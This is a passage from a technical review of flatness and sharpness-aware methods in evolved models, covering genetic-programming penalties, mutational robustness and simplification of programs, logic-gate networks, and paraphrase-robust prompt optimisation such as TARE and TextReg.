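The experiments followed nearly the same protocol as the 2024 study, on 58 datasets from the same collection. The table shows on how many datasets the Jensen-gap penalty was significantly better or worse than each alternative. The group introduced the first alternative, *P-Mixup*, in Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024). It uses the whole loss on blended points as its second objective instead of separating out the gap.

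| Compared with | Test R²: better / worse | Training R²: better / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Whole loss on blended points | 22 / 6 | 9 / 32 |
| Standard GP | 36 / 5 | 0 / 56 |
| Tree size | 29 / 2 | 21 / 30 |
| Grand complexity | 39 / 1 | 28 / 15 |
| Distance correlation | 39 / 1 | 24 / 20 |
| Residual correlation | 43 / 4 | 28 / 14 |
| Tikhonov regularisation | 45 / 0 | 30 / 20 |
| Rademacher complexity | 51 / 1 | 49 / 3 |

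Like the sharpness objective, the Jensen-gap penalty fitted the training data worse than standard GP but made better predictions. The median tree size fell from 55 nodes to 20. Training took 1,041 seconds on average, compared with 250 for the tree-size penalty. When every method had 1,000 seconds, the Jensen-gap penalty was better than standard GP on 39 datasets and worse on 5, and better than the tree-size penalty on 34 and worse on 4.

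When the researchers added noise to the training labels of 36 datasets, the Jensen-gap penalty also beat standard GP on 31 and lost on 2. Against the whole loss on blended points, it won on 19 and lost on 3.

Separating the gap from the rest of the loss plausibly helps in two ways. The whole loss counts training error a second time, which favours close fits, and it compares predictions with blended labels, so label noise enters the penalty. However, only the separated version could adjust τ, and that adjustment alone helped on 12 datasets, so the 22 wins may not all come from the gap itself. The complexity penalties also used a different rule for choosing the final model, as in the 2024 study.

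One dataset shows the kind of model the penalty favours. The task is to predict hourly nitrogen dioxide levels in Oslo from traffic and other variables. Standard GP built a feature from the cosine of the number of cars, which makes little physical sense, and scored 0.82 in training and 0.36 on the test data. With the Jensen-gap penalty, the model used the number of cars directly and scored 0.74 and 0.46. But a linear model might have done just as well. In the study's comparison with other algorithms, the evolved features had a median test score of 0.45 on this dataset, and ElasticNet, a linear model with penalties on its weights, scored 0.46.

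### Is curvature a better target than sensitivity?

The study's Jensen-gap penalty gave significantly better test scores than its finite-difference penalty on 15 datasets, worse scores on 5, and similar scores on the remaining 38. This fits the argument that a regression penalty should tolerate slopes, but the comparison may not have been fair to the finite-difference penalty.

The main problem is the noise level in the finite-difference penalty, which the paper's settings list as a standard deviation of 0.5. A separate test compared 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25, and 0.1 was better than 0.25 on 30 datasets and worse on 5. If results keep getting worse with more noise, 0.5 was a poor choice, and a well-tuned finite-difference penalty might have matched the Jensen gap. It is also unclear what the program computed, because the algorithm as described compares the noisy prediction with the original label,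 which would give the whole loss at the noisy point instead of the change in prediction.

Penalties on sensitivity can work. *Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) penalised the variance of a model's predictions under injected noise, which controlled overfitting better than six complexity measures on 42 datasets.

The clearer advantage of the Jensen gap is that it needs less tuning. Making the distribution of λ much narrower than its standard setting made no significant difference on any dataset, and making it much wider made a difference on only two. Weakening the preference for similar labels changed the results on four. The researchers suggest that real data are often roughly linear over short distances, so the distance between the blended examples matters little. Requiring a constant response is stricter, so the distance over which it applies matters much more.

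The study does not compare the Jensen gap with the 2024 sharpness objective. The two have similar records against standard GP (36 wins each) and against the tree-size penalty, so these results give no reason to prefer either. However, they may have won on different datasets, and the systems that use them also differ.

The theoretical case against sharpness in regression is stronger than the experimental one. Petzka and colleagues' argument for relative flatness depends on labels being locally constant, a condition that even y = 3x violates. A sharpness penalty can still reduce overfitting in regression, because overfitted formulas tend to be both steep and wiggly, but it cannot distinguish a steep correct trend from a steep error. The Jensen gap can distinguish them when the trend is straight, but not when it is curved. To find out whether this matters in practice, researchers would need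 to run both penalties in the same system, tune the strength of each on the training data, and compare them on some datasets with steep linear trends and others with strong curves.

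## Programs judged by test cases

The evolved formulas in the last three sections output numbers, so their errors can rise by a little or a lot. A program that sorts a list or removes the spaces from a sentence either passes a test case or fails it. The published GP versions of SAM, by Bakurov and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, are for numerical regression, and there appears to be no published version for programs like these, with their loops, conditions and strings. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who made random edits to working programs, shortened evolved ones, or tested evolved ones on new inputs.

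### Sharpness under single edits

A single edit to a program, such as deleting, copying or swapping a line, is the natural counterpart of a small change in a network's weights. If the loss is 0 when the program passes all its tests and 1 otherwise, the average sharpness of a passing program is the share of single edits that make it fail a test. The share that leaves every test passing is the program's mutational robustness, which software researchers were measuring years before SAM.

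Worst-case sharpness barely distinguishes one program from another. Deleting the line that returns the answer breaks almost any program, so nearly all would have the maximum sharpness of 1. Average sharpness can distinguish programs, but measuring it takes many test runs. There is no gradient to identify harmful edits, so each edit requires another run of the tests. If 37 per cent of edits are harmless, an estimate of that share from 20 random edits is typically off by 11 percentage points, and one from 600 edits by 2.

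Pass-or-fail scores also don't measure how wrong an answer is. Suppose a program sums a list by starting a total at 0 and adding each number to it. If the total starts at 1 instead, every answer is wrong by one and every test fails. If the program subtracts the numbers instead of adding them, nearly every test fails too, though the answers are much further off. A program that fails every test has zero sharpness, because no edit can make its score worse.

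### Which programs are neighbours?

Wyrwiński and Krawiec (2025), in *Learning Semantics-aware Search Operators for Genetic Programming*, describe the fitness landscapes of programs judged by tests as "extremely rugged", because even a minimal edit often changes a program's behaviour fundamentally. They treat this as common knowledge and do not measure it, and their experiments are on symbolic regression. A simple example of such an edit is changing x + x to x − x, which always returns 0.

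One could instead call two programs neighbours if they behave alike. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, listed all arithmetic programs with up to six operators and defined two distances between them, one based on code structure and one on outputs. The output distance compares only the shapes of the output curves, so it treats x and x + x as identical, although any test with a nonzero input would distinguish them. This is suitable for studying how well neural networks write programs, but not for measuring damage to test results.

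A third option is to let a language model define the neighbourhood. In *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), two algorithms are neighbours if a model wrote one when prompted with the other. The researchers ran an evolutionary search on six design tasks, such as planning delivery routes, and found rugged landscapes with many local optima. In the symbolic regression task, 98 per cent of the candidates were far from the best one, which they attribute to small changes in a formula having large effects. These conclusions rest on plots of the scores. The study's three numerical measures cover how densely the algorithms are connected, but not how much the score changes from parent to offspring.

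Such a neighbourhood depends on the model as well as the program. On the travelling salesman problem, each algorithm had 4.8 neighbours on average with Qwen-Turbo and 2.2 with DeepSeek-Chat. The variants may also be very similar. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models mutate small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result. In 87 per cent of these chains, over 93 per cent of the mutations led back to a program structure that had already occurred. Ordinary GP mutation showed no comparable convergence. Robustness measured with a language model's edits would therefore mostly reflect the few kinds of change that the model tends to make.

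### Robustness from dead code

Even with a fixed set of edits, a program can look robust because it contains code that does nothing. Suppose a program has ten lines, of which five matter, and every edit to those five breaks it. Half of all single edits are harmless. Adding ten dead lines makes three quarters of them harmless, and adding 90 instead makes 95 per cent harmless. Like a rescaled network, the program still computes the same function, so it performs equally well on new inputs.

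A single edit changes only one place in a program, so extra code makes the edit less likely to affect anything important. A search that rewarded this kind of robustness would therefore encourage programs to grow. The sharpness penalties on formula trees tended to have the opposite effect, partly because longer formulas often accumulated more noise.

Counting the lines that matter instead of calculating the share that don't would remove the distortion, because padding leaves the count at five. But that count is roughly the length of the program's working part, so minimising it would amount to penalising size.

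### Random edits to real software

In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues measured how often real software still works after random edits. They tested 22 programs, including the compression tool bzip2 and the search tool grep, with about 150,000 lines of code in total. The edits copied, deleted or swapped statements in the source code or instructions in the compiled assembly code. The researchers made at least 200 variants with each kind of edit and counted a variant as neutral if it compiled and passed all the program's tests.

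To avoid counting trivial changes, they edited only code that the tests ran, and they counted variants that compiled to the same optimised code only once. On average, 36.8 per cent of the edits were neutral, and the proportion was at least 21.2 per cent in every program. The landscape can have these flat areas and still be rugged, because most edits broke something.

Weak tests explain only part of the result. The share of neutral edits was 26.7 per cent for four sorting programs whose tests covered every instruction, 29.8 per cent for four programs with thousands of tests each, and 43.7 per cent for the other software, whose tests varied greatly in quality. The researchers also inspected 35 neutral variants of a bubble sort by hand, and all still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output, ten changed internal values that didn't matter, and six did redundant work.

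Still, the measure depends heavily on the tests. For the audio encoder oggenc, 22.1 per cent of assembly edits were neutral with a suite of ten tests and 72.3 per cent with a separate suite of 40. The larger suite ran more of the code, so it exposed different instructions to editing, and many of these may have been unimportant. This could explain why the neutral share was higher, even though more tests might be expected to catch more harmful edits. A program therefore has no single robustness value to compare with its performance on new inputs.

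One experiment did use held-out tests. The researchers planted five bugs in each of 11 programs, generated 5,000 neutral variants of each program, and ran a held-out test for every bug. At least one variant passed the held-out test for 12 of the 55 bugs, but only 207 of the 55,000 variants (about 0.4 per cent) fixed any bug. Programs with identical results on the original tests can therefore behave differently on new ones. The original programs failed all the held-out tests, so the experiment could detect improvements but not new faults. It also did not compare more robust programs with less robust ones, so it does not show whether robustness improves results on unseen tests.

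### Neutral networks

If many single edits are neutral, a program can change a great deal through a series of them without failing a test. The programs reachable this way form a neutral network. This network resembles the connected region in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition of a flat minimum, except that the steps are edits instead of small changes in weights.

Schulte and colleagues explored such a network around an insertion sort with 175 lines of assembly code. They kept a population of 100 variants, edited them at random, and discarded every offspring that failed a test. After 250 rounds, all 100 programs still sorted correctly, although each was 250 edits away from the original.

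The population also became more robust, even though the researchers never selected for robustness. As with survival of the flattest in Avida, programs whose offspring usually survive leave more descendants. But the programs grew longer too, so padding could explain much of the increase. When the researchers rejected any variant longer than the original, robustness still rose, but only slightly. Something other than length can make code more robust, at least in this program.

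GP researchers have mostly studied neutral networks as an aid to search, because a population that drifts along one can reach solutions that a single edit could not produce. According to the review by Schulte and colleagues, neutral mutations helped digital circuits evolve, and the designers of Cartesian GP, which represents programs as graphs, deliberately used them. In a study of robot movement, however, periods of neutral change did not measurably improve the population's ability to evolve. None of this work addresses whether a program in the middle of a large neutral network does better on new inputs than one at the edge.

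### Shorter programs and unseen tests

Simplification provides more direct evidence about new inputs. Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, worked with Push, a programming language designed for evolution. Push programs still run after one removes any of their instructions, so they are easy to shorten automatically:

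1. Remove one or a few randomly chosen pieces of the program.
2. Run the shorter program on the training cases.
3. Keep it if its errors are exactly the same as before. Otherwise, restore the pieces.
4. Repeat for 10,000 steps.

The researchers applied five versions of this procedure to about 900 evolved programs that had passed all their training cases. The programs solved 24 exercises from introductory programming courses, such as finding the median of three numbers. Each version simplified every program 100 times, and most programs shrank to half their length or less. The table shows how many simplified programs passed or failed the unseen tests.

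| Original program | Simplified version passed | Simplified version failed |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the unseen tests | 289,265 | 3,735 |
| Failed the unseen tests | 53,787 | 102,617 |

Simplification repaired 34 per cent of the versions of failing programs and broke only 1.3 per cent of the versions of good ones, raising the share that passed from 65 to 76 per cent.

Removing code can help only if the code did no harm on the training cases but caused errors on other cases. For example, an evolved program might contain the rule "if the first number is 100, return 0". If no training case starts with 100, deleting the rule changes no training result but corrects the program's answer to a new case that does. Edits to this rule count as harmless when measuring mutational robustness. The flat minimum in the proof about convex losses was misleading for the same reason.

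These results are evidence against the idea that programs with more harmless edits generalise better. A successful simplification removes pieces that one could delete without consequence, so it should leave a program more fragile under deletion. Yet the simplified programs passed the unseen tests more often. Helmuth and colleagues did not measure robustness, and a different set of edits might give another answer, but the experiment gives a clear reason not to reward programs for tolerating deletions.

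Shorter programs were not always better. Of the five versions of the procedure, the one with the shortest average program length ranked last on unseen tests, although the differences between versions were not significant. In 63 of 100 attempts, that version also broke a letter-doubling program that had passed the unseen tests. The training cases evidently did not exercise some of the code that the program needed.

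*Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) reports a similar pattern on 18 problems. Of the programs that passed the training cases, 79.9 per cent generalised perfectly, compared with 84.3 per cent of the final simplified programs from each run. In the runs that reached the smallest size found for the problem, the figure was 100 per cent. This suggests running the search many times and keeping the shortest program, a rule that follows from the description-length argument without relying on flatness.

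### Programs evolved by language models

In recent systems, a language model writes the offspring and an automatic evaluator scores them. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested how well such programs perform on new instances. Their system lets the model run its own experiments on a program before submitting it for scoring. They compared it with OpenEvolve, which generates each new program with a single request to the model.

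One task was to write a rule that decides which job a factory machine should do next. The table gives the average lateness of jobs relative to a published rule, which scores 1, and lower is better. Each figure is the mean of five runs. The new instances had the same settings as those used for scoring, but different random arrivals of jobs.

| Language model | AgenticEvolve, scoring set | AgenticEvolve, new | OpenEvolve, scoring set | OpenEvolve, new |
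|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.840 | 0.846 | 0.911 | 0.923 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.847 | 0.863 | 0.931 | 0.944 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.820 | 0.841 | 0.978 | 0.999 |

The gap between the two sets was at most 0.021 for either system. AgenticEvolve's programs did better on new instances because they were already better on the original ones, not because they overfitted less. The small gap is unsurprising, since each evaluation covered 50 simulations of 2,000 jobs.

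The other task was to pack items into as few bins as possible. AgenticEvolve's programs wasted 3.4 to 4.5 per cent on the scoring set and 2.9 to 4.1 per cent on a standard set of 20 new instances. But the new set was easier. Best Fit, a simple rule that involves no training, wasted 6.6 per cent on the scoring set and 5.8 per cent on the new one. The evolved programs' waste fell by slightly less, which suggests that they overfitted the scoring set by a few tenths of a percentage point.

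Peng and colleagues did not measure flatness, and their system has a simpler way to avoid overfitting. The model has information about how the instances are generated, so it can produce any number of them. In one run, it generated 400 sequences and tuned a packing rule on them before submitting the rule.

Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026) set a harder test of generalisation in *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods*. They evolved Python programs that estimate how likely a language model's factual claim is to be wrong. The search scored the programs on one dataset, and the researchers then tested them on that dataset and eight new ones. The best programs significantly outperformed the strongest existing method on six of the nine and tied with it on one. The programs transferred much less well to a different task, deciding which longer answers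 to reject, where many did worse than the simple method the search had started from.

The more complicated programs generalised better, which surprised the researchers. Their prompt asked for at most three features, meaning quantities computed from the language model's output. Programs written by gpt-oss-120B stayed within this limit, while those written by Anthropic's Claude models used 10 to 30 features. The best Claude program was essentially a weighted sum of 36 features, and the Claude programs did better overall on the new datasets. This is consistent with the results on simplification, because simplification removes code that has no effect on the training cases, whereas the extra features contributed to the score.

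Seleznyov and colleagues say that explanations based on the geometry of the loss surface "do not apply here", because the search builds explicit programs without gradients. They conjecture instead that the language model's prior knowledge and the discrete nature of selection together discourage overfitting, but they do not test this.

Their reason for ruling out the loss surface is weak. Flatness is a property of the solution, and evolution strategies can favour it without computing a gradient. Chiang and colleagues, whose 2023 paper on loss surfaces they cite, even state in their title that generalisation "can be explained without the implicit bias of gradient descent". A weighted sum of 36 features also has 36 coefficients, so one could measure flatness by adding noise to them and recording how quickly the score falls.

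The study gives some indication of what such a test might find. The researchers kept the features of two evolved programs but fitted new coefficients by logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The new coefficients were almost unrelated to the evolved ones, with correlations of −0.23 and 0.06, yet averaged over the eight new datasets they performed only slightly worse for one program and slightly better for the other. The score may therefore be insensitive to many changes in the coefficients, although two separate sharp optima would produce the same result. The objection is stronger for the code around the coefficients, because there is still no agreed definition of its neighbourhood.

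### Logic circuits trained in continuous form

Logic-gate networks avoid most of these obstacles because they become discrete only after training. In the finished network, every node applies one of the 16 possible two-input logic gates, such as AND or OR. During training, each node computes a weighted average of smooth versions of all 16 gates, such as the product of the inputs for AND. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, and after training each node keeps only the gate with the largest weight.

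The last step can make the network less accurate. Suppose a node gives AND a weight of 0.6 and OR 0.4. For the inputs 1 and 0, it outputs 0.4 during training but 0 once only AND remains. The difference in accuracy is called the discretisation gap. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) reduces it by adding random noise to the scores that determine the weights. During training, each node then uses only the gate with the highest noisy score, while the gradient still comes from the smooth average.

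They argue that the noise leads training to flatter solutions. If τ is a temperature setting that divides both the scores and the noise, the average loss under the noise is approximately

L + (π²/(12τ²)) · trace(H)

where L is the loss without noise and H the Hessian with respect to the divided scores. This is the familiar formula for average sharpness, ½·σ²·trace(H). The researchers use Gumbel noise, whose variance is π²/6, and dividing by τ gives σ² = π²/(6τ²). The approximation requires small noise, however. At τ = 1 the standard deviation is already 1.28, larger than the initial spread of the scores, and the experiments used values of τ as low as 0.01.

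On CIFAR-10, the method reduced the discretisation gap by 98 per cent and reached the ordinary network's best accuracy in less than a quarter of the time. Every node trained with the noise settled on a single gate, whereas 49.81 per cent of nodes in the ordinary network never did. Noise alone narrowed the gap, and using a single gate per node during training narrowed it further. Flatness may therefore explain part of the improvement, but a node that has settled on one gate also changes little when discretisation removes the others.

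Tolerance of small changes is directly useful here, as it is for a manufactured part, because discretisation changes the network after training. But the discretisation gap compares two versions of a network on the same images, so closing it is different from closing the generalisation gap. There is little sign in the temperature experiments that more smoothing helped on new images. Lower temperatures reduced the estimated trace, which Yousefi and colleagues interpret as a flatter surface, but final test accuracy was 57.5 per cent at τ = 1, 57.0 at τ = 0.1 and 54.6 at τ = 0.01. The traces were also negative, so a lower value does not necessarily mean a flatter surface.

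## Prompts evolved to survive paraphrase

A prompt is the written instruction given to a language model. Small edits to a prompt can change the results a lot, as they can with a program. But a prompt has more obvious neighbours than a program does, because it can be paraphrased to ask for the same thing in different words. *Beyond Magic Words* (Wan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses these paraphrases to apply SAM's worst-case objective to prompts. Its method, TARE (Textual Sharpness-Aware Evolving), searches for a prompt whose worst-performing paraphrase still works well. TARE needs only the model's answers, not its gradients.

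### One round on a counting prompt

Wan and colleagues illustrate the method with a prompt for counting the objects in a text. The prompt introduces the model as a helpful counting assistant, tells it to count the objects, asks it to think step by step, and asks for only the final number. One language model answers the questions, while a second, the optimiser, writes paraphrases and improves the prompt. With the settings from the experiments, a round goes like this:

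1. The optimiser writes three paraphrases of the current prompt. In one, "helpful" becomes "supportive" and "count" becomes "tally", but all four parts remain.
2. The answering model tries each paraphrase on three training questions, and TARE picks the one with the most errors.
3. The optimiser receives the current prompt, the worst paraphrase, the scores of both and written feedback on the paraphrase's answers. It then writes one repaired prompt.
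4. The optimiser writes three new paraphrases of the current prompt and three of the repaired one. The answering model tries all six on the same questions, and TARE keeps the prompt whose worst paraphrase makes the fewest errors.
5. TARE compares the new worst paraphrase with the previous round's on separate validation questions. It accepts the update only if the loss has fallen by at least a set margin, which may be zero. Otherwise it samples more paraphrases or keeps them closer to the original.

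Suppose that in step 4 the current prompt's three paraphrases make 0, 0 and 2 errors, and the repaired prompt's three make 1 each. TARE keeps the repaired prompt because its worst paraphrase makes one error instead of two. A search based on the average would keep the current prompt, whose paraphrases make two errors in total instead of three.

Each search lasts 12 rounds. It keeps a single prompt and compares it with one alternative at a time, so there is no population, despite the word "evolving".

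Lowering a prompt's worst-case loss can raise its sharpness, although Wan and colleagues treat lowering one as equivalent to lowering the other. If a prompt has an error rate of 40 per cent and its worst paraphrase has one of 50 per cent, its sharpness is 10 points. A repair that reduces these rates to 10 and 40 per cent improves the worst case but raises the sharpness to 30 points. SAM's objective can likewise fall while sharpness rises.

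### Smaller changes to fragile parts

Some parts of a prompt matter more than others. The experiments count an answer as correct only if it matches the expected text exactly, so a slightly different output rule can make every answer fail, while changing the assistant's personality rarely matters. The adaptive version, ATARE, therefore uses a language model to sort the prompt into constraints (such as the output rule), methods (such as thinking step by step) and style. The optimiser then changes the constraints minimally, the methods moderately and the style freely. One resulting variant introduces the model as a "cheerful counter" but still asks for only the final number.

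In the formal description, each part has a sensitivity weight w, and the probability of editing it is proportional to (1/w)^β, with β at least 1. With β = 1 and weights of 0.6 for the constraints, 0.3 for the methods and 0.1 for the style, the probabilities are 11, 22 and 67 per cent. The instructions to the optimiser describe the three levels only in words.

Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025) said in their preprint that ATARE learned the weights from measured rises in loss. The 2026 version replaces this with a fixed ranking of the three levels. The results are the same in both versions, and the preprint's instructions already used the levels, so the experiments probably never measured sensitivity.

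Like adaptive SAM, ATARE allows larger changes to some parts than to others. But adaptive SAM sets the limits by the size of each weight, while ATARE allows the least change where it estimates that changes would do the most damage. ATARE is therefore less likely to find the most harmful paraphrases. If many rewordings of the output rule would break the prompt, ATARE may not fix that weakness.

### Accuracy on four tasks

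Wan and colleagues used four tasks. Three came from Big-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems: counting objects, working out when someone was free, and tracking five objects as people swap them. The fourth was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tested five answering models with two optimisers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They mainly compared their method with TextGrad, in which a language model criticises the answers and uses the criticism to rewrite the prompt.

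The table lists some of the test accuracies, in per cent, with GPT-4o as optimiser. The fixed prompt is an instruction to think step by step.

| Task | Answering model | Fixed prompt | TextGrad | TARE | ATARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | GPT-3.5 | 77.9 | 88.0 | 90.2 | 91.0 |
| Free time | Llama 3 8B | 84.0 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 88.7 |
| Swapped objects | GPT-3.5 | 62.0 | 66.3 | 72.0 | 69.0 |
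| Swapped objects | Llama 3 8B | 50.0 | 55.5 | 57.5 | 67.7 |
| Swapped objects | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| GSM8K | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.9 | 93.3 | 95.5 | 94.7 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 |

TARE beat TextGrad in 36 of the 40 combinations of task, answering model and optimiser and tied in the other 4, with an average gain of 2.6 percentage points. ATARE had the same record, with an average gain of 3.6 points. On GSM8K, both gained only about 1 point. Llama 3 8B scored 81.8 per cent on that task with every method and both optimisers, which suggests that each of these searches ended with its starting prompt.

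The overall pattern is more convincing than any single result, because each Big-Bench Hard test set has only 100 questions. At 85 per cent accuracy, a score from one pass has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Scores such as 88.7 can't come from a single pass, so they are presumably averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't report the number of runs or their spread.

The models all date from 2024, and newer ones may have less to gain. Gemini 1.5 Pro already scored 99 per cent on the swapped objects without any optimisation.

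### Worst case or extra search?

The comparison with TextGrad gave each method the same number of rounds and training questions, but not the same number of model calls. According to the paper's compute formula, which leaves out the validation check, a TARE round tests nine paraphrases on three questions. This takes 27 answers, compared with three for a single prompt. The original SAM experiments gave ordinary training extra computation to compensate, but TextGrad got none. Some of TARE's advantage may come from trying more prompts.

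Wan and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to test which ones matter, with Llama 3.1 8B as the answering model. Removing the search for the worst paraphrase, the optimiser's information about sharpness, or the validation check lowered accuracy. They also replaced GPT-4o with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B to write either the paraphrases or the repairs. This reduced accuracy by less than 5 per cent, except when Llama wrote the repairs for the swapped-objects task.

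Reducing the number of paraphrases is a better test of the worst-case idea. Accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers used one or two paraphrases instead of three in either step 1 or step 4, and using up to eight helped little. With a single paraphrase in step 1, there is no worst one to choose, so the optimiser just gets feedback on a different wording. That feedback may account for most of the benefit. The choice of direction mattered more for SAM on neural networks.

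### Three paraphrases and three questions

Three samples give a weak estimate of a maximum. If one paraphrase in ten breaks the prompt, three random paraphrases miss the problem 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). It would take 29 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one harmful paraphrase. The optimiser's instructions are to look for variations that might perform worse, which could improve the odds, but it has to predict which ones will.

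Three questions are also too few to identify the worst paraphrase reliably. If a paraphrase lowers accuracy from 90 to 70 per cent, the model still answers all three correctly 34 per cent of the time. It also gets at least one wrong 27 per cent of the time when a paraphrase leaves accuracy at 90 per cent. The validation check uses new questions, but it only tests paraphrases that the search has already picked.

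An example in the paper's appendix shows how little information a round can provide. The original prompt and its paraphrase score the same on all three questions, so the paraphrase reveals no sharpness. It also omits the instruction to think step by step, so it isn't a true paraphrase. The optimiser still receives it as the perturbed version and has to make the original more robust.

### A neighbourhood without a measured radius

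SAM's perturbation radius is a number, so anyone can check whether a change in the weights lies within it. TARE's formulas also contain a radius, but a language model judges the distance between two prompts. The paraphrasing instructions set the number of paraphrases and limit them to minor changes that preserve the intent, but they include no radius. Without a measured distance, two prompts may have neighbourhoods of different sizes, and one prompt could seem flatter only because the model changed it less.

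The neighbourhood also depends on which model writes the variants, as it does for programs edited by a language model. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) compares several models that paraphrase questions and finds clear differences in how well they preserve the meaning and how much they vary the wording. A prompt that survives one model's paraphrases may therefore fail on another's.

*Same Question, Different Words* (2025) argues against searching text for the worst paraphrase, partly because a paraphrase's distance from the original is hard to control. Its method instead perturbs a language model's internal representation of a question, under a constraint meant to preserve the meaning, and trains the model to be robust to the change. This is closer to SAM because the size of the perturbation can be measured, but it requires access to the model's internals, which TARE does not.

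Wan and colleagues define neighbours more loosely when they use ATARE to correct worked solutions to science questions. A language model identifies the main mistake in a wrong solution, then writes neighbours that make the same kind of mistake. Feedback on the worst neighbour guides the correction. Accuracy was 0.5 to 3.0 points higher than with TextGrad. However, the model is instructed to make every neighbour as flawed as the original. If it does, all the solutions are wrong, so there is no rise in loss to measure and flatness cannot explain the gain.

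### Are the final prompts flatter?

Wan and colleagues conclude that their methods reduce sharpness and preserve accuracy under paraphrase. But they report accuracy only for the final prompts as written, not for paraphrases of those prompts. Their results are evidence of better performance on new questions, not of greater robustness to paraphrase.

One cannot infer a prompt's robustness to paraphrase from its accuracy. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) measured both for a set of prompts that asked Llama 3 70B whether a patient's record supported a given request. They measured robustness by the flip rate, which is how often the answer changed under three paraphrases. Prompts with similar accuracy had very different flip rates.

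Researchers could test TARE's central claim by giving TARE and TextGrad the same number of model calls, then trying many paraphrases of each final prompt on new questions. The paraphrases should come from a model that wasn't used in the search. No one appears to have independently replicated TARE so far.

### Trading accuracy for stability

Kolbeinsson and colleagues also built a search that rewards stability directly. It scores each prompt by

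½ · accuracy − ½ · flip rate

This penalises the average effect of paraphrasing instead of the worst case. They compared it with a search that optimised only for accuracy, on three tasks involving medical records and with three newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran each search three times, using 50 examples.

The flip rate fell in eight of the nine combinations of task and model, by 7.4 percentage points on average across all nine. But accuracy fell in seven, and the average drop was 3.7 points. The reported figures appear to come from the same examples that guided the search, so they show that one can optimise stability, but not that it helps on new cases.

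A low flip rate can also be misleading, because it measures consistency and not correctness. A prompt that made the model answer "yes" to every question would have a flip rate of zero. On the task of judging whether a record supports a request, the search reduced Llama 4 Maverick's flip rate from 30.9 to 3.6 per cent, but accuracy also fell, from 63.3 to 52.7 per cent. Worst-case loss avoids this problem because it counts wrong answers even when they are consistent.

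A prompt that still works when paraphrased may still be worth some loss of accuracy if people will reword it. Kolbeinsson and colleagues point out that software vendors, hospitals and local teams often use different prompts with the same model. An organisation that never changes its prompt doesn't benefit directly from this stability.

If an application can make several calls per question, it can put the question to the model in several paraphrases and combine the answers. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies models that judge how well a robot has followed an instruction. Averaging a model's scores over five paraphrases of the instruction made them more consistent and more accurate. Training the model to give consistent scores had similar benefits without the extra calls.

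### Overfitting that paraphrases cannot reveal

A prompt can overfit through its content as well as its wording. In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a counting prompt with a rule that tomatoes are vegetables, not fruits. Such a rule may correct a training example but is irrelevant to most other questions. Every faithful paraphrase keeps the rule, so a prompt full of narrow rules can be flat under paraphrase and still generalise badly.

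Lucheng Fu, who shares first authorship of the TARE paper, also led this study. It describes the inefficiency of a prompt as

length in tokens · (1 − average scope of its rules)

where tokens are words or parts of words, and scope is the average relevance of a rule to the questions, from 0 to 1. A 200-token prompt has an inefficiency of 20 if the average scope is 0.9 and 120 if it is 0.4. Scope is hard to measure, so TextReg never computes this number. A language model discards feedback that applies only to particular examples. When the prompt becomes much longer or its rules become narrower, the model gets instructions to shorten or generalise it.

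The researchers optimised prompts on easy tasks and tested them on related ones, for example going from three swapped objects to five or seven, and averaged the results over four runs. Optimisation without this control often hurt performance. With Phi-3.5-Mini as the answering model, prompts from Revolve, another method that TARE had outperformed, did worse than the fixed step-by-step prompt on all six test tasks. TextReg beat TextGrad in 23 of 24 comparisons. On five swapped objects with Llama 3 8B, for instance, TextReg reached 54.3 per cent accuracy and TextGrad 45.9.

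TextReg achieved this without testing any paraphrases. Its gains are closer to those from simplifying evolved programs. TextReg's main comparison leaves out TARE, and the two papers' figures are not directly comparable. With the fixed prompt, Llama 3 8B scored 35.6 per cent on five swapped objects in the TextReg study and 50.0 per cent in the TARE study. This difference between set-ups is larger than any gain TARE or ATARE made over TextGrad.
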